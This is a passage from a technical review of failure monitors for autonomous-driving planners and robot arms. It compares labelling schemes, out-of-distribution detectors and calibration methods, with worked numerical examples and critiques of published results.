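Random samples also brought little improvement in Li and colleagues' study. The two studies suggest that a scorer gains more from examples near the boundary than from a larger number of failures. Most planners already propose some obviously bad trajectories, so another path that runs far off the road adds little.

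In WTR-Drive, Xing and colleagues get more information out of each simulation by recording, for every candidate, whether an at-fault collision or a time-to-collision violation occurs, which object it involves and when it begins. The simulator already computes all of this, so the labels need no extra runs. To predict the object, the network selects one of 32 slots for nearby objects, which all candidates share. Only 71% to 75% of the violations with a known object could be matched to a slot.

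Predicting which object a candidate will hit, and when, could help engineers find the cause of a failure. In one scene, the network gave a colliding candidate a collision probability of 0.84 and identified the right object and time. It gave another colliding candidate only 0.20 and identified the wrong object, which suggests a problem with locating the object or predicting its movement.

It is unknown whether the labels improve driving. WTR-Drive scored 94.66, against 93.70 for the planner it extends, but it also changes how the network represents the scene. The ablation keeps the new labels in every variant and tests other parts, such as a module that feeds information about the candidates into the scorer. Switching that module off changed the score by 0.01 points. WTR-Drive also doesn't use its collision predictions to choose the trajectory.

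### Labels from failures in closed loop

The scorers' labels all come from single four-second plans. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) instead takes its labels from planners driving the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator. The recorded failures are collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and departures from the route. Every simulator step in the two seconds up to a failure is labelled positive, and all other steps negative.

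Their monitor, the Structured Representation Probe, reads vectors for road users, the ego vehicle and the map from inside the frozen planner. It has one set of linear weights for each of these groups, which turns every vector into a risk value ℓᵢ. To combine N values, it uses

g = τ ln[(1/N) Σ exp(ℓᵢ/τ)],

with τ = 1, and converts g to a score between 0 and 1. This is a compromise between averaging, as RiskMonitor does, and taking the maximum, as RiskMonitor-G does. If one of 20 values is 4 and the rest are −4, the average gives a score of 0.03, the maximum 0.98 and this formula 0.73.

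The table compares the probe with a plan-consistency score, which measures how much recent plans and controls have changed. Each cell gives the probe's result first. For the last three columns, Liang and colleagues used the test routes to set each threshold so that at most 5% of the negative steps raise an alarm.

| Planner | AUROC | Positive steps flagged | Failures caught | Average warning time |
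|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.833 / 0.715 | 0.300 / 0.145 | 0.497 / 0.505 | 0.70 / 0.63 s |
| UniAD | 0.868 / 0.751 | 0.439 / 0.175 | 0.725 / 0.573 | 1.12 / 0.77 s |
| VAD | 0.853 / 0.810 | 0.559 / 0.280 | 0.713 / 0.723 | 1.23 / 1.16 s |

The probe catches clearly more failures than plan consistency only on UniAD. On DriveTransformer, it has a much higher AUROC but catches no more failures. One alarm in the two seconds before a failure is enough to count it as caught, while AUROC is calculated over every step. The probe flags roughly 24 of the 40 steps before each failure it catches, and plan consistency flags about 12. The probe therefore gives a steadier warning, but it still misses half of the failures.

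The labels may explain part of the probe's higher AUROC. Liang and colleagues trained the probe on failure labels, whereas the methods they compare it with derive risk from plans and forecasts. One of those methods, adapted from Farid and colleagues, reached an AUROC of only 0.496 on DriveTransformer. A stricter test would use the same labels to train the simple baseline of Advani and colleagues, which uses only the vehicle's state, command and path.

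More detailed labels help the probe. During training, it also predicts whether the coming failure is a collision with a moving road user, a collision with a static object or a broken traffic rule. Without this extra task, its AUROC on DriveTransformer falls from 0.833 to 0.793. This result gives some support to the idea behind WTR-Drive's labels, although the probe is a different kind of monitor.

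The two-second window is a convention, since a driver may have made the fatal mistake five seconds before the crash, or the danger may have appeared only in the last half-second. On DriveTransformer, the same trained probe has an AUROC of 0.856 for failures within one second and 0.803 for failures within three, so earlier warnings are less reliable.

### Labels from the outcome of a whole run

*REAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses even less information. Its monitor, ReAP, tracks robot arms that fold cloth or stack plates, and the only label it needs is whether each attempt succeeded. Failures are easy to collect in this field because a dropped cube does little damage. For one real-robot task, the monitor was trained on just 40 attempts.

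Every step of a successful run has a target of 0. In a failed run of T steps, the target at step t is t/(T − 1), so a run of five steps gets 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The target rises gradually on the assumption that a failed run usually looks normal at first, and nobody has to mark when it went wrong.

Liu and colleagues compared this rising target with a target of 1 throughout each failed run. They trained ReAP's image-based detector on runs of OpenVLA, a robot control model:

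| Target in failed runs | Balanced accuracy | Average alarm time | Time-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.669 | 95% of the run | 0.465 |
| Rises from 0 to 1 | 0.744 | 45% of the run | 0.671 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. A missed failure counts as an alarm at 100% of the run. Time-weighted accuracy also gives more credit for earlier alarms. A monitor that never raises an alarm would score 0.5.

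The constant target probably delays alarms because OpenVLA fails in 46% of the runs, and the first images look much the same whether or not the run will fail. The network therefore learns to give fairly high scores at the start of every run. Liu and colleagues set the alarm thresholds from successful runs, so high early scores in those runs raise the thresholds.

With another monitor, SAFE-MLP, the rising target moved the average alarm earlier, from 93% to 64% of the way through the run, but lowered balanced accuracy from 0.797 to 0.687.

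A second part of ReAP predicts how the scene will look after the robot's proposed movement, then scores that prediction. Its time-weighted accuracy fell from 0.683 to 0.618 when the proposed movement was replaced with one from another run of the same task. The risk score therefore depends on both the current scene and the proposed movement, as a score for a planned trajectory should.

The rising target would need changes before it could work for driving. If a car drives safely for ten minutes and then crashes, the target after five minutes is 0.5, even if nothing was wrong yet. Bench2Drive's two-second labels avoid this problem, but they require knowing when the failure happened, which a simulator records automatically.

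### What the simulator leaves out

As with the distance-based labels, recorded traffic can make bad driving look safe. Suppose a candidate moves fully into another lane just in front of a faster car. The recorded car does not brake and hits the ego vehicle from behind, which does not count as an at-fault collision. A scorer trained on such labels could learn that cutting in is acceptable.

Results in more realistic tests are much worse. An early-stage version of DriveSTA scored 99.2 for avoiding at-fault collisions on a set of difficult recorded scenes, but 89.7 when the scenes continued with computer-generated images and traffic that reacted. The continuations may also be harder in other ways, so the traffic's reactions may not explain the whole drop. The complete planner scored 95.1 on NAVSIM but finished only 55% of the route on average in the closed-loop simulator HUGSIM.

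CARLA's traffic reacts, but its images and road users are artificial. Liang and colleagues tested their probe, without changing it or its threshold, on 20 routes from another CARLA benchmark. It raised an alarm on 2.8% to 5.6% of negative steps and caught 50% to 68% of the failures. The probe therefore works on new routes in the same simulator, but Liang and colleagues note that use on real roads would need separate validation.

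Labels also depend on the planner that produced the trajectories. DriveSTA proposes trajectories and then refines them, and Rao and colleagues trained a scorer for each stage. On the initial proposals, the first scorer's choices averaged 94.4 and the second's averaged 93.9. On the refined trajectories, the first scorer's choices averaged 93.5 and the second's averaged 94.7.

ReAP loses accuracy in a similar way. Its time-weighted accuracy on OpenVLA was 0.701 when Liu and colleagues trained it on runs of OpenVLA itself, but 0.629 when they trained it on runs of π0, another robot control model. On tasks absent from its training data, it scored 0.568, not far above the 0.5 of a monitor that never raises an alarm.

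Better planners will also produce fewer failures to learn from. In the Bench2Drive results listed by Sun and colleagues, UniAD succeeds on 16% of the 220 routes and SparseDriveV2 on 70%. One pass through the benchmark therefore gives about 184 failed drives with UniAD and 66 with SparseDriveV2. The remaining failures may also differ in kind, so a monitor trained on the older planner's crashes could miss them.

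## Can failures be recognised from normal driving alone?

A detector can avoid the shortage of crashes by learning only from ordinary driving, or from a robot's successful attempts, and flagging inputs unlike its training data as suspect. This is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. It needs no rule that defines a crash, but it assumes that failures mostly happen in unfamiliar scenes or look unfamiliar themselves.

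### From random points to scenes and back

REDOUBT's detector uses flow matching to turn random points into vectors like those from the planner's scene encoder. Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a random point z₀ from a simple distribution and take the vector z₁ of a training scene.
2. Pick a random time t between 0 and 1 and move that fraction of the way from one to the other, to zₜ = (1 − t)z₀ + t z₁.
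3. Train the network to predict the velocity z₁ − z₀ from zₜ and t, with a squared error.

Many such lines pass near the same point, so the network learns their average velocity there. These averages form a velocity field. A random point that follows the field from t = 0 to t = 1 ends up where training scenes are common.

To score a new scene, the detector follows the field backwards from the scene's vector to a starting point. The log-likelihood of the scene is

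log p(z₁) = log p₀(z₀) − ∫ ∇·u(zₜ, t) dt,

where p₀ is the simple distribution, u the velocity field and the integral runs from 0 to 1. The first term measures how likely the starting point is. The second corrects for stretching, because a flow that spreads points apart also thins them out.

Suppose each vector is a single number, p₀ is a standard normal distribution, and familiar scenes follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The flow then moves z₀ to 3 + 0.5z₀. This halves the distance between points, so the integral is ln 0.5, and subtracting it adds 0.69.

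| New scene | Starting point | log p₀ | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1 | −1.42 | −0.73 |
| 5.0 | 4 | −8.92 | −8.23 |

The second scene is far less likely, so the detector would flag it first.

Wang and colleagues start from a mixture of several normal distributions because real scenes form clusters. This raised the average AUROC from 75.5% to 82.1% in reactive traffic, but by less than one percentage point in the other two test modes.

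### Recognising rare scenes

As in the earlier test of the energy score, the rarer half of nuPlan's 73 scenario types counts as unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues trained the planners only on the more common half, which makes up 95% of the data.

The table compares the new method's average AUROC over the four planners with that of three older methods that use the same vectors. Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the average training scene, scaled by how much the training scenes vary. The nearest-neighbour method uses the distance to the closest training scenes, and the third method fits a mixture of normal distributions directly to the vectors.

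| Method | Open loop | Non-reactive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 73.4% | 74.7% | 73.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 75.7% | 75.1% | 75.7% |
| Mixture of normals | 74.0% | 75.5% | 75.7% |
| Flow matching alone | 83.2% | 78.5% | 80.8% |
| Flow matching with energy score | 85.2% | 83.0% | 82.1% |

The last row is REDOUBT's full detector. It beats the older methods partly because it uses the energy score, which they do not. Flow matching alone beats the best older method by 7.5, 2.9 and 5.1 points.

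PlanTF accounts for about two thirds of the improvement from adding the energy score in non-reactive traffic. For this planner, flow matching alone reached 69.1% and the energy score alone 70.2%, but together they reached 81.4%. The rough calculation used earlier for GameFormer's collisions gives only 76.7% if the two scores are independent. This result also needs reproducing before anyone relies on it.

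The FPR95 is less encouraging. When its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar scenes, the full detector also accepts 55% to 61% of rare ones, depending on the test mode. In 1,000 scenes of ordinary driving, 950 would be familiar and 50 rare. At the error rate from the reactive test mode, the detector would flag about 48 familiar scenes and 19 rare ones, so about seven in ten alarms would be for familiar scenes.

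Some of the misses may occur because a rare scenario type resembles a common one, rather than because the detector is flawed. Driving through a passenger drop-off area without stopping, for example, may look much like following a lane.

### What the joint recall counts

REDOUBT combines the detector with the violation heads and the energy score, which assess the planner's decision. It calls a decision safe only if both checks pass:

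| | Certain decision | Uncertain decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar scene** | Safe | Unsafe |
| **Unfamiliar scene** | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Wang and colleagues report that the combined system finds 90.5% of potentially unsafe scenarios in reactive traffic, compared with 65.7% and 55.3% for two baselines. But their definition of "potentially unsafe" includes every rare scenario, whether or not a violation followed. The recall has three parts:

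| Category | Stated definition | Points of recall |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and uncertain | Familiar type, with a violation | 1.16 |
| Unfamiliar and certain | Rare type, without a violation | 10.73 |
| Unfamiliar and uncertain | Rare type, with a violation | 78.64 |

By these definitions, 10.73 points come from drives in which nothing went wrong. Violations in familiar scenes, which an OOD detector is least likely to catch, contribute only 1.16. The system missed 9.47% of the potentially unsafe scenarios, and the paper does not break these misses down by category. The system could therefore have caught anywhere from 11% of the violations in familiar scenes, if they made up all the misses, to 100%, if they made up none.

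High recall is also easy to reach here. A monitor that always raised an alarm would have 100% recall, and one that flagged every rare scenario type and nothing else would have at least 89.4%. The paper reports no precision or false-alarm rate for the combined system.

By a rough estimate, the false-alarm rate could be high. If the detector's scores for familiar and rare scenes follow normal distributions with equal spread, then at an AUROC of 82%, a threshold that flags 90% of the rare scenes also flags about half of the familiar ones. Under the same assumption, the FPR95 would be 64%, close to the 61% in the paper. The violation check could catch some rare scenes that the detector misses, which would allow a stricter threshold, but it would also add false alarms.

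The categories themselves are doubtful. Taken literally, the figures mean that at least 80% of the rare scenarios ended in a violation, and at least 75% for PLUTO alone. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, PLUTO collided or left the road in only a few per cent of scenarios, and it is hard to believe that it performs so much worse in rare scene types.

More likely, "uncertain" refers to the monitor's own output. The 78.64 points would then be scenarios that both checks flagged, and the 1.16 points would be scenarios that only the violation check flagged. In that case, the table doesn't show how many violations the system caught. Showing that would require a count of actual violations in each category.

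### Scoring the plan instead of the scene

A detector that scores only how likely a scene is gives every candidate trajectory in that scene the same score, so it cannot tell a sensible plan from a bizarre one. *Conditional Flow Matching for Continuous Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Guillen-Perez, 2026) applies flow matching to trajectories instead. Its method, Deep-Flow, learns how likely each trajectory is, given the scene and the lane in which the trajectory ends.

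An eight-second path has 160 coordinates, but 12 numbers capture more than 99% of the variation between human paths. Deep-Flow works with these 12 numbers, which keeps the paths smooth and makes it practical to calculate the stretching term exactly. On recorded drives from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, low likelihood identified safety-critical events with an AUROC of 0.766.

Simple rules had selected those events, so the figure mainly measures agreement with the rules. Guillen-Perez also found unusual behaviour that such rules miss, including crossed lane boundaries and odd manoeuvres at junctions. Some of these cases may be real problems that the test counts as false alarms.

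A rare trajectory can also be the right one. If a child runs into the road, the safe plan may be a swerve that hardly any human in the data performed, while driving straight on looks normal. Deep-Flow gives winding and jerky manoeuvres more weight in training, which should make a swerve look less unusual, but the likelihood then no longer reflects how often people drive that way.

### Robot arms that learn only from success

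Robot manipulation offers a more direct test of whether a detector can find failures without training on them. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a failure detector for robot arms that learn from human demonstrations. The demonstrations all succeed, so a failed attempt soon produces something they do not contain, such as a part slipping out of the gripper.

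FAIL-Detect's best score, logpZO, also uses flow matching, but from observations to noise. The network f learns to predict Z − O, where O is an observation (image features and the robot's state) and Z is random noise. For a new observation, a single step gives the noise estimate

Ẑ = O + f(O, 0),

and the score is the squared length of Ẑ. This avoids the stretching term, which is hard to estimate when an observation contains hundreds or thousands of numbers.

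Xu and colleagues expect estimates to look like ordinary noise for familiar observations and to be larger for unfamiliar ones. The score may work for a different reason. If training pairs each observation with random noise that averages to zero, the best prediction at the start of the line is f(O, 0) = −O. For example, if O is 3 and the noise values are −1, 0 and 1, the targets are −4, −3 and −2, which average −3. A perfectly trained network would therefore give Ẑ = 0 for every familiar observation.

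The score then measures the network's error rather than a likelihood. It can still detect failures, because networks usually make larger errors on unfamiliar inputs. Random network distillation, the study's second-best score in simulation, relies on this tendency. It trains one network to copy the outputs of another whose weights are random and fixed, and uses the copying error as the score.

### A threshold from successful runs

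Normal scores change during a task, so FAIL-Detect sets a separate threshold for each time step. It splits successful runs into two groups and averages the first group's scores at each step. For each run in the second group, it finds the largest amount by which the score exceeds that average at any step. The threshold at each step is the average for that step plus the 95th percentile of these amounts.

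If the average scores at three steps are 10, 12 and 20 and the 95th percentile is 4, the thresholds are 14, 16 and 24. A score of 18 then raises an alarm at the second step but not at the third. Xu and colleagues also use a version whose band changes width over time. Their printed formula subtracts the score from the average, which would measure how far the score falls below the average, so anyone implementing the method should check the sign.

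This is a form of conformal prediction. Under its assumptions, at most 5% of new successful runs should trigger a false alarm, but it doesn't guarantee how many failures the detector will catch. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) makes the same point about all detectors trained on one class. Developers can measure the false-alarm rate and compare detectors on chosen datasets, but they cannot give an absolute detection rate because they have no representative sample of what the detector might encounter.

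FAIL-Detect needs no examples of failure, but setting its threshold also requires runs of the trained robot that someone has marked as successful.

### How many robot failures it finds

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores on four simulated tasks, such as placing a square nut on a rod and passing a hammer between two arms. They also had two real robot arms fold a towel and clean up a spill. To test unfamiliar conditions, they raised the camera by 10 cm in simulation and used different towels with the real robot.

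With the best score for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. A balanced accuracy of 76% could mean that the monitor catches 57% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the successes. The best score was chosen separately for each setting after the results were known, so someone who has to choose one score in advance should expect lower accuracy.

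The flow-based score was the most consistent, ranking first in nine or ten of the 16 simulated comparisons (the text and a figure caption give different counts) and in seven of 12 on the real robot. It took about 0.04 seconds per step, while STAC, an earlier method that compares 256 sampled action sequences, took 1.45 seconds.

Many alarms came as something visibly went wrong, for example when the gripper lost its hold on the nut. That is early enough to stop a robot arm and try again, but an alarm that comes after a car has left the road is too late. To give a useful warning in driving, the detector needs the scene or the plan to become unusual before the violation, and we can't infer from the robot results how often that happens.

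The thresholds still worked with the raised camera in simulation but not under the changed conditions on the real robot, where most scores flagged too many runs and some flagged nearly all of them, including successful ones. One robot controller, trained without any green towels, still cleaned up the spill in 76% of 50 runs with one. If a monitor had flagged all of those runs, about three quarters of its alarms would have been false.

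Xu and colleagues suggest that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures. They also tried setting the threshold from successful runs under the new conditions. This helped, but it works only if developers know the new conditions in advance and can collect enough runs. For the crumpled towel, they had 13 runs to set the width of the band, but a strict 5% limit on false alarms requires at least 19.

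### Is an unfamiliar scene a dangerous one?

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a monitor should detect a model's errors, and that unfamiliar inputs are only a stand-in for them. The earlier driving examples showed that a model can handle an unfamiliar input correctly or fail on a familiar one.

They measured both problems with image classifiers. They knew which test images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count how many classification errors it caught. When the unfamiliar images showed objects from unknown classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most of the 18 tests, because the classifiers also misclassified familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones.

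The false alarms are easiest to see when images are brightened. One classifier was right on 93.7% of the original images, 80.4% after a moderate increase in brightness and 37.9% after a strong one. A detector that rejected all the moderately brightened images would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one. Counting those images as unfamiliar is a choice, as is splitting nuPlan's scenario types in half.

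Unknown classes are a special case because a classifier has no correct label for them, so every alarm is justified. Planning has no equivalent, because a planner can pass an object it has never seen before without hitting it if it keeps enough distance. Rare driving scenes are therefore more like the brightened images, and some alarms will be false even if the detector perfectly separates rare scenes from normal ones.

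A survey with several of the same authors, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), also recommends judging monitors by the errors they catch, but still advises testing them on different kinds of unfamiliar input, because a monitor that catches errors in fog may miss those caused by a faulty sensor. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a monitor's target as inputs on which the model is not acceptably accurate. That wording suits planners because a scene often has several acceptable trajectories.

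Detectors that use a trained model's own features can also miss unfamiliar inputs. The position paper *Position* argues that such features are the wrong basis for detecting them, since a network trained to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other. REDOUBT's encoder learned to plan in common scenes and could similarly discard whatever makes a new scene unusual. If an overturned lorry and a parked one produce nearly the same vector, flow matching cannot separate them.

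Guérin and colleagues suggest training the detector only on examples that the model gets right. One of their classifiers misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images. With one type of detector, removing misclassified images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at about 68%. A driving monitor could do the same by leaving out training scenes in which the planner's trajectory overlaps an obstacle or road edge.

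### Why use both checks?

Wang and colleagues reply that checking the scene and checking the decision complement each other. There is a good argument for this, even if unfamiliar scenes are often harmless. The violation heads also learned from the common scenario types, so their low risk scores are less trustworthy in unfamiliar scenes. An OOD alarm would then be a reason to distrust a low score, but not evidence that the trajectory is dangerous.

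*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) applies this idea to robots that predict the results of their actions with a learned world model. In a simple example, a simulated car drives into a danger zone that is missing from the training data, and the model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place. A detector that looked only at the predicted scene would not flag it, because it resembles the training data. Seo et al. therefore train several networks to predict the next state and measure how much their predictions differ.

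They combine the two checks in one safety margin,

min(ℓ, κ(ε − u)),

where ℓ is negative for a known kind of failure, u is the disagreement, ε is the highest disagreement allowed and κ is a positive scaling factor. A negative margin means unsafe. With ℓ = 0.6, u = 1.5 and ε = κ = 1, the margin is −0.5, so the system rejects the action even though it resembles no known failure. Familiar data are enough to set ε, but the known failures still need labels.

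If either check can raise an alarm and each wrongly flags 5% of safe decisions, together they wrongly flag between 5% and 10%, depending on how much their false alarms overlap. The OOD check is worth the extra false alarms only if it finds failures that the violation heads miss. Researchers could test this by comparing how often violations follow decisions with a low predicted risk in unfamiliar and familiar scenes. Wang and colleagues ran the simulations needed for this comparison, but their published results do not include it.

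## When can a risk score be read as a probability or a guarantee?

Risk scores only have to rank decisions correctly to be used with an alarm threshold, but weighing the danger of a crash against the harm of reacting requires a probability. Suppose an emergency stop is a thousandth as bad as a collision and always prevents one. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a collision exceeds 0.1%. A vehicle can apply this rule only if about one in 1,000 decisions with a risk score of 0.1% would end in a collision.

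REDOUBT's violation heads and RiskMonitor output values between 0 and 1, which look like probabilities, but their developers have not reported whether violations occur at the predicted rates.

### Two monitors with the same ranking

Suppose two monitors score the same 1,000 decisions:

| | Easy scenes | Difficult scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 900 | 100 |
| Violations | 18 (2%) | 30 (30%) |
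| Output of monitor A | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Output of monitor B | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Both monitors rank every difficult scene above every easy one, so both have an AUROC of 0.776. But only monitor A's outputs match the actual failure rates.

A *reliability diagram* makes the difference visible. It groups decisions by the monitor's output and plots each group's average output against the share of the group that ended in a violation. Monitor A's two points lie on the diagonal, where the two values agree, and monitor B's lie far below it. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by group size:

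ECE = Σ (n_b/N) |f_b − p_b|,

where group b contains n_b of the N decisions and has an average output of p_b and a violation frequency of f_b. For monitor B, this is 0.9 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.212.

The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)² over decisions, where p is the output for a decision and y is 1 if a violation followed and 0 otherwise. It can be computed without grouping decisions. Lower is better for both measures.

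| Monitor | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.776 | 0 | 0.039 |
| B | 0.776 | 0.212 | 0.093 |
| Always outputs 0.048 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.046 |

The monitor in the last row outputs the base rate for every decision, so its scores are perfectly calibrated but do not separate risky decisions from safe ones. The Brier score reflects this weakness because it depends on both calibration and separation.

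Rare failures make a low ECE even easier to achieve. If one decision in 10,000 fails, a monitor that always outputs zero has an ECE of 0.0001. ECE is also an average, so it can be low even when errors are large in part of the range. Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026), in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, predicted whether drivers on motorways were about to change lane. One of their models had an ECE of only 0.056, but when its output was between 0.2 and 0.4, drivers changed lane much more often than predicted.

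A change that improves a score's ranking can worsen its calibration. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied robot control models that act on images and written instructions. Averaging a model's confidence over all the steps so far separated successful attempts from failed ones better, but generally increased the ECE. Failed attempts received lower confidence than successful ones, but their confidence was still far too high.

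### What a retention curve measures

Wang and colleagues describe one of their results as better uncertainty calibration. That result is based on the area under an *error-retention curve*, which they produce by replacing the planner's trajectories with recorded human ones, starting where the predicted imitation error is highest.

For example, four plans might have errors of 2.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 m, which average 1.0 m. If the predictions rank them correctly, replacing the plans one at a time with error-free ones, highest predicted error first, lowers the average to 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 and finally 0 m, and the area under the curve is 0.25. If the predictions swap the two worst plans, the average is still 0.85 m after one replacement, and the area rises to 0.39. Predictions of 0.28, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02 m are all ten times too small, but they still give the ideal area of 0.25 because the area depends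 only on the order of the predictions.

For PlanTF, the area was 0.263 with REDOUBT and 0.282 with the better of the two baselines, while a perfect ordering would give 0.239. Across the four planners, REDOUBT closed between 35% and 73% of the gap between the better baseline and a perfect ordering. These results are good evidence that REDOUBT orders imitation errors well, but they are no evidence that a predicted error of 0.5 m is right on average. We can infer even less from them about collisions, since a plan can differ from the human's and still be safe.

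### Correcting for the base rate

Rebalancing the training data shifts a monitor's outputs by a known amount if nothing else changes. Let π be the base rate in use and π′ the share of failures in training, after any weighting. Bayes' rule then gives

true odds = output odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [π′/(1 − π′)],

where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p). *Misaligned by Design* (2025) attributes this correction to Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) and shows that weighting the classes in the training loss has the same effect as changing their shares.

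RiskMonitor needs the correction because Xiong and colleagues undersample the safe plans and then weight the two classes so that each contributes equally, which makes π′ equal to 0.5. At the 8% base rate in their recordings, an output of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a probability of 8%, and an output of 0.9 to 44%. If one plan in 10,000 failed, the same outputs would correspond to 0.01% and 0.09%.

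The formula assumes that failures look the same in both settings and only their share differs. This assumption is doubtful when a monitor moves from city streets to a motorway. The correction also magnifies small errors at the top of the scale. At a base rate of one in 10,000, an output of 0.99 becomes 1.0% after correction, while 0.999 becomes 9.1%. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) notes that the correction gives perfect probabilities only if the model is perfect for its rebalanced data.

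Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured the effect on five public datasets with two kinds of tree-based models. Undersampling the larger class to the size of the smaller one raised the average ECE from 0.052 to 0.186 but lowered the AUROC only slightly, from 0.850 to 0.839. On the most unbalanced dataset, where 1.4% of cases were positive, the ECE rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the small training sets of about 50 cases, because another balanced set of that size gave almost the same error. But that set had the same artificial base rate, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the base rate from that of the training set's size.

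Class weights did much less harm in Liu's tests, raising the ECE only to 0.058. This result may not carry over to neural networks, because tree models can fit their training data so closely that weights make little difference. The size of the shift has to be measured on the actual monitor.

Liu also tested SMOTE, which adds artificial positive cases by interpolating between real ones. The base-rate correction does not fix the outputs of a model trained with SMOTE, because the artificial cases change what positives look like as well as how many there are. Scorers trained on constructed failures, such as human trajectories shifted across the road edge, probably have the same problem.

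### Why focal loss distorts the outputs further

Like Li and colleagues' scorer, RiskMonitor is trained with focal loss, which pulls both models' outputs towards 0.5. Lowering a safe plan's score from 0.25 to 0.05 reduces the loss very little, but the penalty is still large in the rare case that a plan scored 0.05 fails.

Suppose a plan's probability of failure in the balanced data is r. The network minimises

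r(1 − p)²(−ln p) + (1 − r)p²(−ln(1 − p)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the r that belongs to each output p. An output of 0.75, for example, belongs to r = 0.95. The base-rate correction then turns r into a probability for ordinary driving:

| Output | Cross-entropy, base rate 8% | Focal loss, base rate 8% | Focal loss, base rate 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.8% | 0.5% | 0.0005% |
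| 0.50 | 8% | 8% | 0.01% |
| 0.75 | 21% | 62% | 0.19% |
| 0.90 | 44% | 97% | 3.7% |

Someone who corrected for the base rate but forgot the focal loss would read an output of 0.90 as 44%, when the correct figure is 97%. These figures assume that training reaches the minimum of the loss, which real networks only approximate.

### Recalibrating on held-out data

A more reliable approach is to learn the correction from decisions that played no part in training. *Temperature scaling* divides the monitor's logit z by a constant T before converting it to a probability:

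p = 1/(1 + exp(−z/T)).

Developers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the held-out decisions. Values above 1 move all outputs towards 0.5 and values below 1 move them away from it, but neither changes the order of the outputs.

Xiong and colleagues leave calibration to future work and suggest temperature scaling for it. In the calculation above, the focal loss shrinks the logits by a nearly constant factor of about 2.7, so a temperature T of about 0.37 would almost undo its effect. But temperature scaling cannot undo the rebalancing, because an output of 0.5 has a logit of zero and stays at 0.5 whatever T is. At a base rate of 8%, that output should become 0.08.

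*Platt scaling* solves this by adding a constant, so that the new logit is αz + β. For a monitor that behaved exactly as in the table, α would be about 2.7 and β about −2.44 at a base rate of 8%. *Isotonic regression* fits a step function that never decreases, so it can correct different parts of the range by different amounts, but it needs more data than Platt scaling.

Kılınç and colleagues used isotonic regression to lower the ECE from 0.056 to 0.022 for one model and from 0.093 to 0.036 for another. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Their data contained far more lane changes than ordinary motorway driving does, so the recalibrated outputs would still need a base-rate correction before use on the road.

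Recalibration also requires observed failures, which are scarce. If one decision in 10,000 fails, developers need about 500,000 held-out decisions to observe 50 failures. Near approaches are common enough in recordings to recalibrate RiskMonitor, but its score would then estimate the probability of a near approach, not a crash.

### A check against executed paths

Mundane, Manoharan and Singh (2026), in *EGT*, compared predicted probabilities of success with what happened when a simulated wheeled robot drove each path over rough ground. They trained a flow-matching model on 8,808 simulated drives to predict where the robot will go when its controller tries to follow a given path. For each new path, the model generates 30 possible drives. The predicted probability of success is the share of these that stay within 1 m of the path and complete at least 80% of it.

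The robot then drove 650 paths on unfamiliar terrain, once each. It succeeded on 598 and failed on 52 by tipping over, getting stuck or straying too far.

| Predicted success | Runs | Average prediction | Observed success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | 61 | 6.6% | 21.3% | 12.9–33.1% |
| 0.80 to below 0.96 | 40 | 92.0% | 100% | 91.2–100% |
| 0.96 to below 1 | 64 | 96.7% | 100% | 94.3–100% |
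| Exactly 1 | 485 | 100% | 99.2% | 97.9–99.7% |

The ECE over these four groups is about 0.028. Half of it comes from the first group, where the model's predictions were too low. It gave those paths an average 6.6% chance of completion, but the robot completed about one in five.

The paths with a predicted success of 100% matter more for safety, and four of those 485 paths failed. Thirty generated drives are too few to distinguish a perfectly safe path from a slightly risky one. If each drive had a 1% chance of failing, all 30 would still succeed 74% of the time. Generating more drives would give a finer-grained probability, but not necessarily a more accurate one, because the model may be unable to generate the failure that actually occurs.

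The interval for the failure rate in the last group, the paths that looked safest, runs from 0.3% to 2.1%. That is informative for a slow robot, but the upper bound is seven times the lower. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs, even if none of them fail.

### Guaranteeing a distance instead

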